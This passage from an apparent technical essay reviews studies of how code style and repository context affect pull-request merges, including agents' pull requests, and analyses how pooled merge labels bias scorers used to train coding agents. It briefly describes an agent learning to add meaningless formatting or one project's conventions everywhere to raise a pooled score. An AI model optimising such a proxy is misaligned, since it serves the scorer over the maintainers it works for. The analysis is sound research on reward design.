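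Allamanis and colleagues tested Naturalize on ten popular Java projects. For each file, they trained the model on the project's other files and checked whether its suggestions included the name the programmer had used. Accuracy reached 94% even when they made the tool offer suggestions at half of the places where it could. Accuracy for formatting was 98%. Standard Java tokens omit spaces and indentation, so they had to turn these into tokens to measure formatting.

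A harder test used 500 methods, each randomly left alone or altered by changing one name or one piece of whitespace. With false alarms limited to 5%, the tool caught 40% of the altered methods. A project that used it as a filter at that setting would annoy few contributors but would still admit most of these breaches.

They also tested transfer across projects by averaging the probabilities from the project's own model with those from a model of many other projects. At a suggestion rate of 60%, this improved accuracy by about 3% for variables and types and about 10% for method calls. The improvement shrank when the tool made fewer, more confident suggestions. Method calls probably gained more because many projects call the same libraries, while on average only 14.8% of variable names occurred in more than one project.

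Finally, they submitted 18 renaming patches to five well-known projects. According to the abstract, 14 were accepted, although another passage of the paper gives 12. Four of the projects merged patches, and the fifth didn't respond. The patches only made names more consistent, so maintainers evidently see some value in consistency for its own sake. But the researchers had picked the tool's highest-confidence suggestions and submitted no inconsistent patches for comparison, so the result doesn't show that maintainers reject code for fitting badly.

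Naturalize, which learns conventions from a project's existing code, suggested renaming `e` to `t` in the testing tool JUnit. JUnit's developers rejected the suggestion because their convention was to use `e`. When the researchers showed them the code that had led to the suggestion, the developers changed that code to use `e` as well. Naturalize had correctly learned a common practice in the project, but the developers considered that practice a mistake. Any measure of fit has this weakness, because it compares a change with the existing code, including the parts that maintainers would like to replace.

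### Are merged changes more predictable?

Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Bacchelli (2015), in *Will they like this?*, tested whether projects' merge decisions matched the survey by Gousios and colleagues, in which integrators considered conformance a top priority. They used cross-entropy from language models to score how similar submitted changes were to the code of popular open-source projects, then compared accepted changes with rejected ones. The rejected changes were significantly less similar to the project's code. Less similar changes were also more likely to undergo thorough review.

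"Significantly" here means the difference is unlikely to be chance. In a large sample, even a difference too small to help predict any single decision can be significant. Hellendoorn and colleagues also found that contributors with more experience of a project wrote code that conformed to it more closely. Experienced contributors may have their work merged for other reasons, such as a better grasp of what the project needs or the trust of its maintainers, so experience may explain some of the association between fit and merging.

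Sri-iesaranusorn, Kula and Ishio (2021), in *Does Code Review Promote Conformance?*, examined 27,736 reviewed patch revisions from OpenStack, a large set of cloud computing projects. They measured how closely each patch, before and after review, resembled previously accepted OpenStack patches. Accepted patches conformed more closely than abandoned ones, and patches tended to conform more closely after review, especially in Python. The paper plots these differences but gives no effect sizes and doesn't control for patch length or author, so it is hard to tell how large the differences are.

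If review itself improves fit, comparing final versions will exaggerate how well fit predicts merging. For example, two patches might fit the project equally badly when submitted. A reviewer asks for a dozen changes to one and merges it, while the other's author loses interest after a week. The merged patch ends up fitting much better, although fit had nothing to do with why the other was abandoned. A researcher who wants to know whether fit influences the decision should therefore score the version first submitted. Scoring the final version measures how closely merged code resembles the codebase, which is what matters to a trainer who uses merged changes as examples to imitate.

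### Style differences in 50,092 pull requests

Zou, Xuan and colleagues (2019), in *How does code style inconsistency affect pull request integration?*, measured fit with explicit rules. They collected 50,092 closed pull requests from 117 Java projects and chose 37 criteria that appeared in both Google's and Oracle's Java style guides, such as tabs, line length, brace position, the case of names and the presence of documentation comments. They ran the style checker Checkstyle on every file that a pull request modified, before and after the change.

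The inconsistency score is the number of criteria, from 0 to 37, on which at least one file in the pull request differed before and after the change. The researchers did not penalise a pull request for breaking a rule that the file already broke. For example, a file counted as consistent on tabs if it used them both before and after, or at neither point. Half the pull requests scored 0 or 1, and the mean was 2.12. Line length was the most common difference, in almost 30% of pull requests. The share of pull requests with no inconsistency was 15.6% in one project and 79.3% in another.

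The researchers had to correct the merge labels before they could relate the scores to merging. GitHub showed 11,923 of the pull requests as unmerged, but the researchers found that 2,921 of these, almost a quarter, had been merged. This can happen when a maintainer applies the commits by hand instead of using the merge button. Training on GitHub's status field alone may therefore penalise an agent for changes that the project accepted.

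They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a merge, and gave each project its own baseline merge rate. The factors included the inconsistency score and eight controls. The researchers log-transformed and standardised these, so each coefficient shows how the odds change with an increase of roughly one standard deviation. The table gives the largest coefficients and those for the size of the change.

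| Factor | Coefficient | Odds of merging multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor's earlier merged pull requests | 0.874 | 2.40 |
| Open pull requests waiting in the project | −0.321 | 0.73 |
| Style inconsistency | −0.276 | 0.76 |
| Average commit size | −0.139 | 0.87 |
| Number of files changed | −0.061 | 0.94 |

In a typical project, a pull request that is average on every factor has about an 88% chance of being merged. A one-standard-deviation increase in its style inconsistency lowers that to about 85%, while the same increase in the contributor's record raises it to about 94%.

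Zou and colleagues also report an effect size, Cohen's f-squared. It is the extra share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains when a factor is added, divided by the share still unexplained. The model explained 31.2% of the variation with style and 29.1% without it, which gives an f-squared of 3.1%. By convention, 2% is the minimum for a small effect and 15% for a medium one.

Even an f-squared of 3.1% may be too high. The paper's method section defines f-squared using only the variation that the measured factors explain, but its calculation also includes variation from differences between projects. Under the stated definition, the two shares of explained variation are 16.8% and 15.5%, and f-squared drops to about 1.6%, below the threshold for a small effect.

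The style coefficient also includes some of the effect of size. A pull request that changes forty files has many more chances to differ on some criterion than one that changes a single file, and the inconsistency score had a correlation of 0.74 with the number of files changed and 0.68 with average commit size. The researchers removed from each size measure the part that the style score could predict, so any effect that style and size share counts as an effect of style. If the standardised measures all have a variance of 1, reversing this step changes the style coefficient to −0.276 + 0.74 × 0.061 + 0.68 × 0.139, or about −0.14. One standard deviation of inconsistency would then reduce the odds of a merge by about 13% instead of 24%.

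Other features of the design probably make the effect look smaller than it is. A contributor who removes the only tab in a file gets the same inconsistency point as one who adds the first, although most maintainers would welcome the removal. A file that already contains one over-long line can take a hundred more without a change in its score. Zou and colleagues give the example of a project that allows 140 characters per line. A line of 200 would break the project's limit but go uncounted, because both lengths exceed the criterion's limit of 100. The study also leaves out new files. Errors like these make it harder to distinguish pull requests that fit from those that don't, and usually pull a coefficient towards zero.

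Of the 37 criteria taken separately, 31 had a significant negative association with merging, but only tabs (2.5%) and line length (2.0%) reached the 2% threshold. The rule that method names start with a lower-case letter had an effect of 0.04%. Almost everyone who writes Java follows this rule, and such rare breaches can't explain much of the variation in outcomes, even if maintainers would reject every one.

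Style had a larger association with the time a pull request took to close (f-squared of 4.8%), though the calculation has the same problems. This is consistent with what integrators told Gousios and colleagues, that they would rather discuss a style problem than reject the change. If so, most of the harm from breaking a convention is extra work for the reviewer, which a merge label doesn't record.

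### Rules that are the same for every project

*Does Code Quality Affect Pull Request Acceptance?* (2019) tested general rules rather than each project's own conventions. The researchers ran PMD, a tool that checks code against a standard set of rules, on more than 36,000 pull requests to Java projects. The rules cover coding style, overly long methods, oversized classes and duplicated code. They found that the flaws PMD flagged had no effect on whether a pull request was accepted.

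This result and those of Zou and colleagues don't show that maintainers care about their own habits and ignore general quality. PMD can find a long method, but it can't check whether a change works, solves the right problem or is needed, and these are the general qualities most likely to decide whether it is merged. Some of PMD's rules are also matters of taste. A project whose existing methods run to 200 lines may not object to another that long, so a PMD warning can reflect a difference in taste as easily as a fault.

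The studies also used different projects, controls and measures, so differences in method may explain why one found a small effect and the other found none. A direct comparison would take one set of pull requests, measure how many PMD warnings each change adds and how far it departs from the conventions of the files it edits, and include both measures in one model. Together, the two studies suggest that surface features of the code, local or general, explain little of the merge decisions used as training labels. They provide much less evidence about the code's deeper features.

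### Where measures of fit go wrong

The most serious gap in these measures is architecture. An n-gram model uses only the last few tokens, and Checkstyle's criteria apply to one file at a time. A patch that duplicates `fetch_with_retry` may resemble the project's other code line by line and so score well on both measures. A database query in the wrong module has the same tokens as one in the right module, and a missing changelog entry has no tokens to score. Code near the edit rarely shows these conventions, so omitting them from the scores matters more for agents than it might for a regular contributor.

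High fit doesn't guarantee correct code either. In a project with many loops that compare neighbouring rows, the export function's faulty `range(len(rows) - 1)` is a common expression, so the model will assign it a low cross-entropy. Correcting the bug could even raise the cross-entropy.

A change may fit poorly because the contributor broke a convention, made a mistake, or added something new to the project. The first code in a project to open a network connection will contain names and sequences that the model has never seen, and a maintainer may still gladly merge it. Some indirect evidence suggests that unusual text accompanies mistakes. *Judging a commit by its cover* (2016) reports a significant correlation between the cross-entropy of commit messages and whether the project's build succeeded, across more than 120,000 open-source commits. That study scored only the messages, but the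 same may well be true of code. If so, some of the apparent penalty for poor fit is really a penalty for defects, which any project would impose.

These methods can miss a convention that projects strictly enforce. If a project rejects every commit that its automatic formatter would change, contributors run the formatter before they submit. No pull request then breaks the rule, so a regression can't estimate the penalty for breaking it. The result would look the same if nobody cared about formatting, but an agent that failed to run the formatter would have its commits rejected. In the study by Zou and colleagues, 90 of the 117 projects had declared style requirements or set up a checking tool, so some of the smallest effects may belong to the rules that projects enforce most strictly.

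### Fit in agents' pull requests

These results come from code that people wrote before coding agents were in common use. Zou and colleagues, for example, used only pull requests that had closed before January 2016. The typical outside contributor then may have known a project only slightly and brought habits from elsewhere. *Precedent or Intent?* found that agents tend to follow nearby code, so their patches may all score well on names and formatting, which would leave little variation to relate to merging. The patches could still differ a great deal in whether they reuse the right helper.

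Research on agents' pull requests has concentrated on outcomes and reviewers' comments, and has rarely measured how well a change fits its codebase. Farrag notes that earlier comparisons of agents' and people's pull requests describe outcomes and that none measures what reviewers point to. The nearest evidence concerns other properties of the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of coding agents' fixes for performance problems, found that a repository's history with agents mattered more to whether a fix was merged than any property of the fix it measured. Repositories that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of the fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%.

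The same study found that the share of deleted lines in a fix was strongly associated with acceptance in repositories that decided case by case, but had no association with it in repositories that rarely merged agents' work. Fit could easily follow the same pattern. A project that closes nearly every agent pull request without reviewing it will also close the ones that fit, so averaging it with projects that read each patch carefully would make fit look less important than it is in the careful projects.

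Size is likely to be an even bigger problem than it was for Zou and colleagues. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* found that nearly 40% of agents' pull requests combined several tasks and that "too large" was among the top three reasons for rejection. A patch that combines tasks will touch more files, differ from them in more ways and be less likely to be merged, even if its author followed every convention.

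A study could avoid these problems with existing technology. It would take the first submitted version of each agent pull request and score only the added lines, using one model of the repository as it stood that day and another of similar projects. It would compare merged and closed patches of similar size within the same repository, and leave out repositories that merge or close almost everything. Because an average can hide a single breach of convention, it should also record the least probable tokens in each patch. If closed patches need more bits to encode than merged ones only under the repository's own model, local habits are the likely explanation. If they need more under both models, the cause is more likely to be a defect or unfamiliar functionality.

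A large language model could replace the n-gram models and would catch more, because it can process whole files and even detect that a helper already exists. But if its training data included the repository, it may also have included the merged patches. This is the same problem of training on later code, but it is harder to detect than with an n-gram model, where the researcher knows exactly which code was counted. The safest remedy is to use only pull requests opened after the model's training data ends.

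## Estimating how much the outcome depends on the repository

Two repositories can treat the same change differently because one merges a larger share of changes regardless of the code, or because its maintainers give more weight to some property of the code. Only the second difference reflects local taste, but both affect the merge labels. A multilevel model, which is a regression for grouped data, can separate them if the data are good enough.

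### Base rates and project-specific weights

The model predicts the chance that repository j merges a pull request from some property of the change, x:

logit P(merge) = b0 + u_j + (b + w_j)x

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. A 75% chance of merging means odds of 3 to 1 and a logit of about 1.1. The other terms are:

- b0, the logit in an average repository when x is 0.
- u_j, the repository base rate, which is how far repository j lies above or below the average for reasons unrelated to x.
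- b, the weight of x that all projects share.
- w_j, the project-specific weight, which is how much more or less project j rewards x than the average project does.

The model treats u_j and w_j as random draws with a mean of zero and estimates how widely each one varies. A model with only u_j has random intercepts. Adding w_j gives it random slopes as well.

For example, let x be 1 if every new function in a patch has a docstring (a description written inside the function) and 0 if none has. Suppose b0 is 1.1 and b is 0.4.

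| Repository | u_j | w_j | Chance of merging without docstrings | Chance with docstrings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0 | 75% | 82% |
| Lenient | +1 | 0 | 89% | 92% |
| Strict | −1 | 0 | 52% | 62% |
| Wants docstrings | 0 | +1 | 75% | 92% |
| Dislikes docstrings | 0 | −1 | 75% | 62% |

Suppose an agent always writes docstrings. The lenient repository and the one whose maintainers want docstrings both merge 92% of the agent's patches, so no analysis of those labels could tell the two repositories apart. To estimate w_j, a researcher needs patches with and without docstrings in the same repository.

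The shared weight b also mixes general quality with common conventions. If the maintainers of most sampled projects prefer docstrings, b will be positive, even though a project without them could be just as good.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance that lies between groups:

ICC = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is the variance of u_j across repositories, and σ² is the variance among pull requests to the same repository. A merge decision is binary, so it has no ordinary σ². Statisticians therefore assume that each pull request has a hidden score and is merged if the score passes a threshold. In a logistic model, the variance of this score within a repository is fixed at π²/3, or about 3.29, so the ICC becomes τ² / (τ² + 3.29).

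An ICC of 0.2 on this latent scale means that two pull requests to the same repository have hidden scores that correlate at 0.2, after allowing for everything else in the model. It doesn't mean that the repository determines a fifth of the decisions.

### Agents and people in the same repositories

Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, asked whether repositories differ more in how they handle agents' pull requests than in how they handle people's. The agent data came from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests on GitHub. Russo used the pull requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened between 24 December 2024 and 30 July 2025 in repositories with more than 100 stars.

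For comparison, he downloaded up to 200 pull requests per repository from the same period and removed those by bots and known agents. Some of the rest may still contain agents' work that left no trace. In 280 repositories, each group had at least ten merged or closed pull requests, for a total of 10,623 by agents and 36,102 by people.

Russo then fitted a random-intercept model to each group, controlling for pull request size and for the repository's popularity, main language, activity, codebase size and age. He modelled rejection, so a positive u_j here means a stricter repository. The variance of u_j was 2.39 times as large for agents as for people (95% confidence interval 1.71 to 3.47).

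Turning these variances into rejection rates requires an average rate. The table below uses an assumed rate of 25% for both groups, which is a logit of −1.10. The standard deviation of u_j is 1.10 for agents and 0.71 for people, so a repository one standard deviation stricter than average has a logit of about 0 for agents and −0.38 for people.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of u_j | 1.22 | 0.51 |
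| ICC | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Rejection rate, one standard deviation more lenient | 10% | 14% |
| Rejection rate, average repository (assumed) | 25% | 25% |
| Rejection rate, one standard deviation stricter | 50% | 40% |

If u_j follows a normal distribution, about two-thirds of repositories lie between the lenient and strict rows. Based on the repository alone, an agent's patch could therefore have a 10% chance of rejection in one fairly ordinary repository and a 50% chance in another.

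The difference between the groups doesn't depend on when Russo collected the records. He downloaded the human data in June 2026, about eleven months after the agent data ended, which gave people's slower pull requests more time to reach a decision. To correct for this, he counted any human pull request resolved after 30 July 2025 as still open. The correction mattered for his results on waiting times but barely changed the variance ratio for rejection, which was 2.36 without it.

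The choice of agent may account for part of the difference. Of the 392 repositories in a related analysis, 285 had received pull requests from only one of the five agents, and the comparison with people could not control for which agent was used. If one agent does worse work than the others, repositories that use only that agent will look stricter than they are. Merge rates can differ widely between agents. In *Merged, Not Measured*, the study of performance fixes, projects merged 73% of Codex's closed fixes and 30% of Devin's.

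Repositories also differed more in requests for changes than in rejection. The ICC for whether a reviewer formally requested changes was 0.55 for agents and 0.43 for people. This could be because some projects fix breaches of convention during review instead of rejecting the work, as integrators described to Gousios and colleagues. But reviewers can't request changes in a repository where nobody reviews pull requests, so much of the variation may come from whether any review takes place.

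### Size as a placebo

Russo also ran a placebo test on pull request size, which reviewers can't have influenced because the author sets it before review begins. If repositories differed more for agents only because of how they review agents' pull requests, there should be no such difference in size between the groups.

In the placebo test, the ICC for the number of changed lines was 0.10 higher for agents than for people (95% interval 0.05 to 0.15), and the ICC for the number of changed files was 0.09 higher. In the same records, the gap for waiting time was about 0.14. The intervals overlap, and Russo did not test whether the waiting-time gap is really larger. The ICC for rejection uses a different scale, so subtracting the placebo result from it would not give the effect of review.

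The placebo result shows that agents' pull requests to one repository resemble each other more than people's do. Perhaps a single developer launches most of them with similar instructions, or the project gives agents only one kind of job. The rejection model controls for size, but the resemblance probably extends to things the model leaves out, such as task difficulty. Two projects with identical standards could therefore have different rejection rates because one gives its agents harder work.

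### Decisions in 11,230 projects

*Pull Request Decisions Explained*, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, examined a much larger collection of 3.3 million pull requests from 11,230 GitHub projects, all from before coding agents came into use. Its main model gave each project its own intercept and gave each of 46 factors the same weight in every project. The most important factor, whether the person who closed the pull request had also submitted it, accounted for 31% of the explained variance, and the top five factors together accounted for 83%. Factors describing the project, such as its age, team size and number of open pull requests, together accounted for about 1%.

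That 1% does not contradict Russo, because the percentages divide up only the variance that the 46 factors explain and leave out whatever the projects' own intercepts explain. The 1% means that a project's measurable attributes explain little about its decisions. Similarly, Russo found that codebase size and age accounted for only 9% of the variance between repositories in agents' rejections.

Two versions of R², the share of variance that a model explains, help separate the project's contribution from that of the measured factors. Marginal R² counts only the measured factors, and conditional R² adds the groups' intercepts, so the difference is the project's contribution. Russo notes that Zhang and colleagues reported both. In the model by Zou and colleagues, the difference was about 14 percentage points, while style inconsistency added one or two.

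In 43.6% of the pull requests that Zhang and colleagues collected, the submitter also decided whether to merge. The merge labels for these pull requests don't record a second person's opinion of the code, though they may still contain information, because an author who closes their own pull request has often found a fault in it.

Pull requests were less likely to be merged when the submitter made the decision. Among those with comments, 74.5% were merged when the submitter decided and 82.1% when someone else did. Among those without comments, the rates were 88.3% and 93.3%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that submitters learn of problems from comments or failed checks and withdraw their own work.

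### Repository history and the content of a fix

*Merged, Not Measured* directly measured each repository's record with agents instead of estimating u_j. For each performance fix, the researchers calculated the share of the repository's earlier agent pull requests that it had merged by the time the fix opened. They then predicted acceptance for 1,102 closed fixes, adding one group of factors at a time. They judged the predictions by pseudo R², which is 0 for a model that uses only the overall merge rate and rises towards 1 as the predictions improve.

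| Factors added to the model | Pseudo R² |
|---|---|
| Controls, including the cause of the slowness, tests, size, review and stars | 0.053 |
| Which agent wrote the fix, and the style of its description | 0.119 |
| Shape of the change, mainly the share of deleted lines | 0.144 |
| Whether the fix adds new machinery, such as a shared cache | 0.145 |
| The repository's history with agents, and the submitting account's standing there | 0.232 |

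The repository's history, the last group added to the model, improved the fit the most. This was not because it was added last, since removing it from the full model also reduced the fit more than removing any other group. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the earlier merge rate multiplied the odds of acceptance by 1.30. Once the model included that rate, popular repositories no longer seemed less likely to merge a fix.

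The predictions improved when the researchers also counted later decisions, because those decisions carry information that nobody had at the time. A trainer should therefore calculate base rates only from earlier decisions.

A second experiment in the same study suggests that the content of a fix does matter, although the table seems to show that it hardly does. The researchers drew 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository. They gave a language model the titles, descriptions, file lists and excerpts of the changes, but not the outcomes, and asked which fix it would merge. It chose the merged one in 33 of the 40 pairs, compared with about 20 expected from guessing.

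Both fixes in a pair were for the same repository, so its base rate can't have helped the language model choose between them. The materials also left out the rest of the codebase, so the model could do little to check either fix against the project's conventions, though it may have remembered some well-known projects from its training. The reasons it gave concerned readability, modest claims, and whether a fix replaced code or added machinery that the problem didn't need. Under the transfer test, these are mostly general qualities.

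So general quality probably did affect these decisions, and the researchers' hand-coded categories missed much of it. The evidence is limited to 40 pairs, all from repositories that had both merged and rejected fixes by the same agent.

### What a repository's base rate contains

u_j includes every stable difference between repositories that the model doesn't measure, and several of these have nothing to do with the code. A large spread in u_j therefore doesn't necessarily mean that projects have strong and differing conventions.

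Repositories may differ in their policies on agents' contributions. In *Merged, Not Measured*, repositories merged only 3 of 48 fixes from accounts that GitHub listed as having no association with the project. Most of these accounts belonged to agents, and some of the repositories may not accept agents' work. Russo found a stated policy on agents' contributions in only 7 of 316 repositories, too few to explain much of the variance in rejection even if all seven enforced it strictly. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md were present in 53.5% of repositories, but whether a repository had one explained almost none of the variance.

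Self-merging raises the base rate of some repositories. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests through the account of the developer who runs them, and *Merged, Not Measured* found that this developer also merged 81% to 95% of the merged fixes, depending on the agent. Of 306 such merges, 209 happened within an hour, and almost none of these had any written comment. One repository owner took four minutes to merge a Codex fix that was supposed to store a result for reuse but never stored it, so the program kept recalculating it every time. A trainer would see only a merged pull request from a repository that accepts agents' work.

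Heavy workloads and automatic rules lower the merge rate. Zhang and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in the number of open pull requests reduced the odds of a merge by 18%. Devin closes its own pull requests after a week of inactivity, which accounts for 37 of the rejections in *Merged, Not Measured*. No person had commented on 26 of those. A busy project that takes ten days to respond would therefore appear to reject Devin's work.

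Conventions can contribute to u_j too. An agent that never writes changelog entries will fail in every project that requires them. Since x is then 0 in all its pull requests, the model can only fit those failures with a low base rate. This might partly explain why repositories differ more for agents than for people, whose habits vary more within one project, but Russo's comparison can't show how much of the difference it explains.

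### How to estimate project-specific weights

Only the spread of the weights w_j across projects measures local taste. None of the models described so far estimates this spread, because Russo, Zhang and colleagues, and Zou and colleagues all let the intercept vary by project but not the weights.

Zhang and colleagues refitted their model separately for small, medium and large teams. A one-standard-deviation increase in their measure of whether the contributor was a core member raised the odds of merging by 42% in small teams and 19% in large ones. The weight of a factor can therefore differ with the kind of project, although core membership is not a property of the code.

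*Merged, Not Measured* links acceptance to a property of the code, the share of deleted lines. In repositories where maintainers decided case by case, a ten-percentage-point increase in that share multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.24. The study detected no effect in repositories that rarely merged agents' work, but that estimate rests on only 165 fixes, so the effect may be just as large there. If it is smaller, maintainers' taste may not be the reason, because the code cannot affect the decision when maintainers close agents' pull requests unread.

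The same study compared merged and rejected fixes within 74 repositories that had both. The merged fixes deleted a larger share of lines in 50 repositories and a smaller share in 23. The study had about two closed fixes per repository on average, and with so few, chance would reverse the order in some repositories even if every project gave deletions the same weight. The result therefore doesn't show that 23 projects prefer code that only adds lines.

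To work out how much data a proper estimate would take, suppose that x has a standard deviation of 1 within each repository, that each repository merges 75% of pull requests, and that w_j has a standard deviation of 0.3. If b is 0, increasing x by one standard deviation raises the chance of a merge to 80% in a repository where w_j is 0.3 and lowers it to 69% where w_j is −0.3.

The standard error of the weight estimated from n pull requests in one repository is roughly

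1 / √(n × 0.75 × 0.25)

With 50 pull requests, this gives 0.33, slightly more than the spread the researcher wants to measure. With a separate regression for each repository, the estimated weights would have a standard deviation of about 0.44, and more than half of their variance would be noise. A multilevel model accounts for this noise by pulling each estimate towards the average. With these numbers, a repository whose separate regression gives a w_j of 0.6 would get an estimate of about 0.27.

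About 35 such repositories would give the researcher an 80% chance of detecting that the weights vary at all. With only 15 pull requests in each, the researcher would need about 240 repositories, and probably more, because the formula underestimates the number needed when a repository has only three or four rejections. If x varies half as much within each repository, the researcher needs four times as many pull requests per repository for the same precision. This is a serious problem with agents, whose patches may be very uniform.

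Russo's sample is nearly large enough, with an average of 129 resolved pull requests by people and 38 by agents per repository. However, only about 40% of the agents' pull requests in the wider dataset received a review or comment from another account, which would leave roughly 15 per repository. Russo's models include the size of each change but none of the properties that conventions concern. Someone would have to download the code as first submitted, score it on those properties, and exclude the pull requests that their own authors merged or closed.

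The meaning of w_j also depends on how the researcher defines x. A project-specific weight on the inconsistency score by Zou and colleagues would show how strictly each project enforces consistency, but not which style it prefers. To find projects with opposite preferences, the researcher has to score properties without reference to the surrounding code, such as the share of new functions that have docstrings.

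Even then, past pull requests might mislead, because contributors who write docstrings may also write better code. An experiment could rule this out. Maintainers would review patches blind, as in METR's study, but each patch would have two versions that differ only in x, and each maintainer would see one, chosen at random. If docstrings raised acceptance in some projects and lowered it in others by more than chance would explain, the difference would have to come from the maintainers' preferences.

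## What a model learns when merge labels from many projects are pooled

A multilevel model gives each repository its own weights. A single scorer trained on pooled merge labels instead applies one set of preferences to every project, unless its input reveals which project a change belongs to.

### The best score a pooled classifier can give

Suppose a classifier scores each patch from the patch alone, with nothing to identify the repository. For a patch c, it outputs f(c), the predicted probability that maintainers will merge c. The training loss is −log f(c) if the patch was merged and −log(1 − f(c)) if it was closed without merging.

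Among all the pooled patches that look like c, let q be the share that maintainers merged. The average penalty on those patches is

−q log f − (1 − q) log(1 − f)

Its slope with respect to f is −q/f + (1 − q)/(1 − f), which is zero only when f = q. The classifier therefore does best by outputting the pooled merge rate for patches of that kind. Splitting that rate by repository gives

f(c) = Σ_j P(j | c) × P(merge | c, j)

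Here P(merge | c, j) is the chance that repository j merges c, and P(j | c) is the share of patches like c that came from repository j. So the pooled optimum is an average of the repositories' merge rates for c, with each repository weighted by its share of those patches. More labels or a larger model will bring the classifier closer to this average, but not to the right answer for any one repository.

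### Two projects that want opposite styles

In the first hypothetical case, project A supplies 90% of the labels and prefers snake_case, while project B supplies 10% and prefers camelCase. The two styles are equally common among the patches submitted to each project.

| | Merged by A | Merged by B | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| snake_case | 80% | 40% | 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76% |
| camelCase | 40% | 80% | 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 80% = 44% |

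The pooled scores are roughly right for A and wrong for B, where camelCase does better. An agent that maximises the pooled score will write snake_case everywhere, and B will merge 40% of the agent's patches when it could have merged 80%. A trainer who watches only the overall merge rate will hardly notice the problem, because that rate is 76% and the best possible is 80%.

The pooled scores also depend on how many patches in each style go to each project. Suppose that 90% of patches to A use snake_case and 90% of patches to B use camelCase, as we might expect when contributors know the project. Then A and B each supply half of the camelCase patches, and the pooled score for camelCase rises from 44% to 60%, although the maintainers' preferences haven't changed. The score for snake_case is about 80%.

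If A and B supplied equal numbers of labels and the styles were again equally common, both styles would score 60%. A pooled scorer that gives both naming styles the same score is therefore weak evidence that projects have no naming preference, since strong preferences in opposite directions would produce the same result.

The arithmetic is the same if A stands for nine projects that share a convention and B for a tenth that doesn't. Capping the number of labels from each project therefore won't protect an unusual project from a convention that most others share.

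### A habit that no maintainer cares about

The second case involves a formatting habit, such as leaving a blank line after every docstring. Projects C and D supply equal numbers of labels. C merges 90% of patches and D merges 30%, whether or not the blank line is there. But 80% of the patches to C have the blank line, compared with 20% of those to D.

Patches with the blank line come mostly from C, so their pooled merge rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78%. For patches without it, the rate is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30%, or 42%. The classifier learns to score patches with the blank line 36 points higher, and an agent trained on that score will add blank lines to all its patches.

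*Merged, Not Measured* found a difference of this kind in agents' pull requests for performance fixes. The median description was 97 words long for merged fixes and 271 for rejected ones. Within Copilot, Codex and Devin taken separately, however, neither length nor the use of bullet points or bold text differed detectably between merged and rejected fixes. Codex writes descriptions of about 40 words and has the highest acceptance rate, while Copilot and Devin write 250 to 400 words and have lower rates. A trainer who looked only at the pooled medians might conclude that maintainers dislike long descriptions, which the comparisons within each agent don't support. The pooled difference arises in the same way as for C and D, except that the groups here are agents.

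Removing a single group can reverse the sign of an association in pooled data. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) compared agents' pull requests with and without a co-authorship trailer, a line that credits another author. Those with the trailer had a merge rate of 55.6%, and those without it 77.5%, a gap of 21.8 percentage points. Codex, which supplied half of the data, had a high merge rate and hardly ever used the trailer. Without Codex, pull requests with the trailer had the higher merge rate, by 23.7 points. Neither gap measures the effect of adding a trailer, and the study attributes the reversal to the mixture of agents.

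Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, found associations that reversed when they compared pull requests within repositories instead of pooling them. For example, pull requests whose titles nearly duplicated another's had 0.85 times the odds of being merged as the rest in the pooled data, but 1.51 times the odds when the comparison was made within each repository and the results were combined. They warn that a model can appear to learn about risk while mostly learning the mixture of repositories.

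### Comparing changes within one repository

The obvious remedy is to compare each patch only with others from its own repository. The trainer pairs a merged patch, a, with a closed one, b, and fits a score s so that the merged patch wins with probability

e^s(a) / (e^s(a) + e^s(b))

Comparing merged and closed changes within a repository works because the repository's base rate cancels out. Suppose the logit of merging change c in repository j is u_j + s(c), where u_j sets the repository's base rate and s(c) is the change's score. The chance that a is merged and b closed is then proportional to e^(u_j + s(a)), and the chance of the reverse is proportional to e^(u_j + s(b)). Dividing either by their sum removes the shared factor e^u_j. Statisticians call this conditional logistic regression.

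In the second case, one patch has the blank line and the other doesn't. In project C, the chance that the first is merged and the second closed is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, and the chance of the reverse is also 9%. In D, both chances are 21%. Among pairs with one merged and one closed patch, the merged patch has the blank line half the time in each project, so the scorer learns no preference.

The same procedure does not fix the first case. In project A, the snake_case patch is merged and the camelCase patch closed with probability 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, and the reverse happens with probability 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%. So snake_case wins six in seven of A's comparisons and, by the same calculation, one in seven of B's. With 90% of comparisons coming from A, snake_case wins 79% overall, and the scorer will rate it higher in B too.

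In the multilevel model, comparing within repositories removes the base rates u_j but still uses one weight for every project. The only way to fix the first case is to give the scorer information about the repository.

Comparing patches only within the same repository also reduces the training data, because a repository that merged all its patches, or closed them all without merging, supplies no pairs. In *Merged, Not Measured*, only 74 of 582 repositories had both a merged and a rejected fix. The two patches in a pair may also differ in task, size and author. If Codex wrote most of a project's merged patches and Devin most of the closed ones, the scorer can still learn to prefer Codex's style, so the trainer should also match pairs by agent when there is enough data.

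### Hidden context in preference learning

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies a more general form of this problem. It uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects people's judgements but is not an input to the model learning from them. Its example is a college admissions chatbot trained on user preferences. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority a little and harms the minority a lot. In pooled merge labels, the repository is the hidden context, and project B is in the position of the low-income students.

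"Distributional Preference Learning" proves that a model trained on comparisons, where people choose the better of two options, ranks options by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. Regression on numerical ratings instead ranks options by their average value. The two methods can rank options differently because a comparison shows which option someone prefers but not how strongly. A classifier trained on merge labels behaves like the regression, since its optimum is an average of merge rates.

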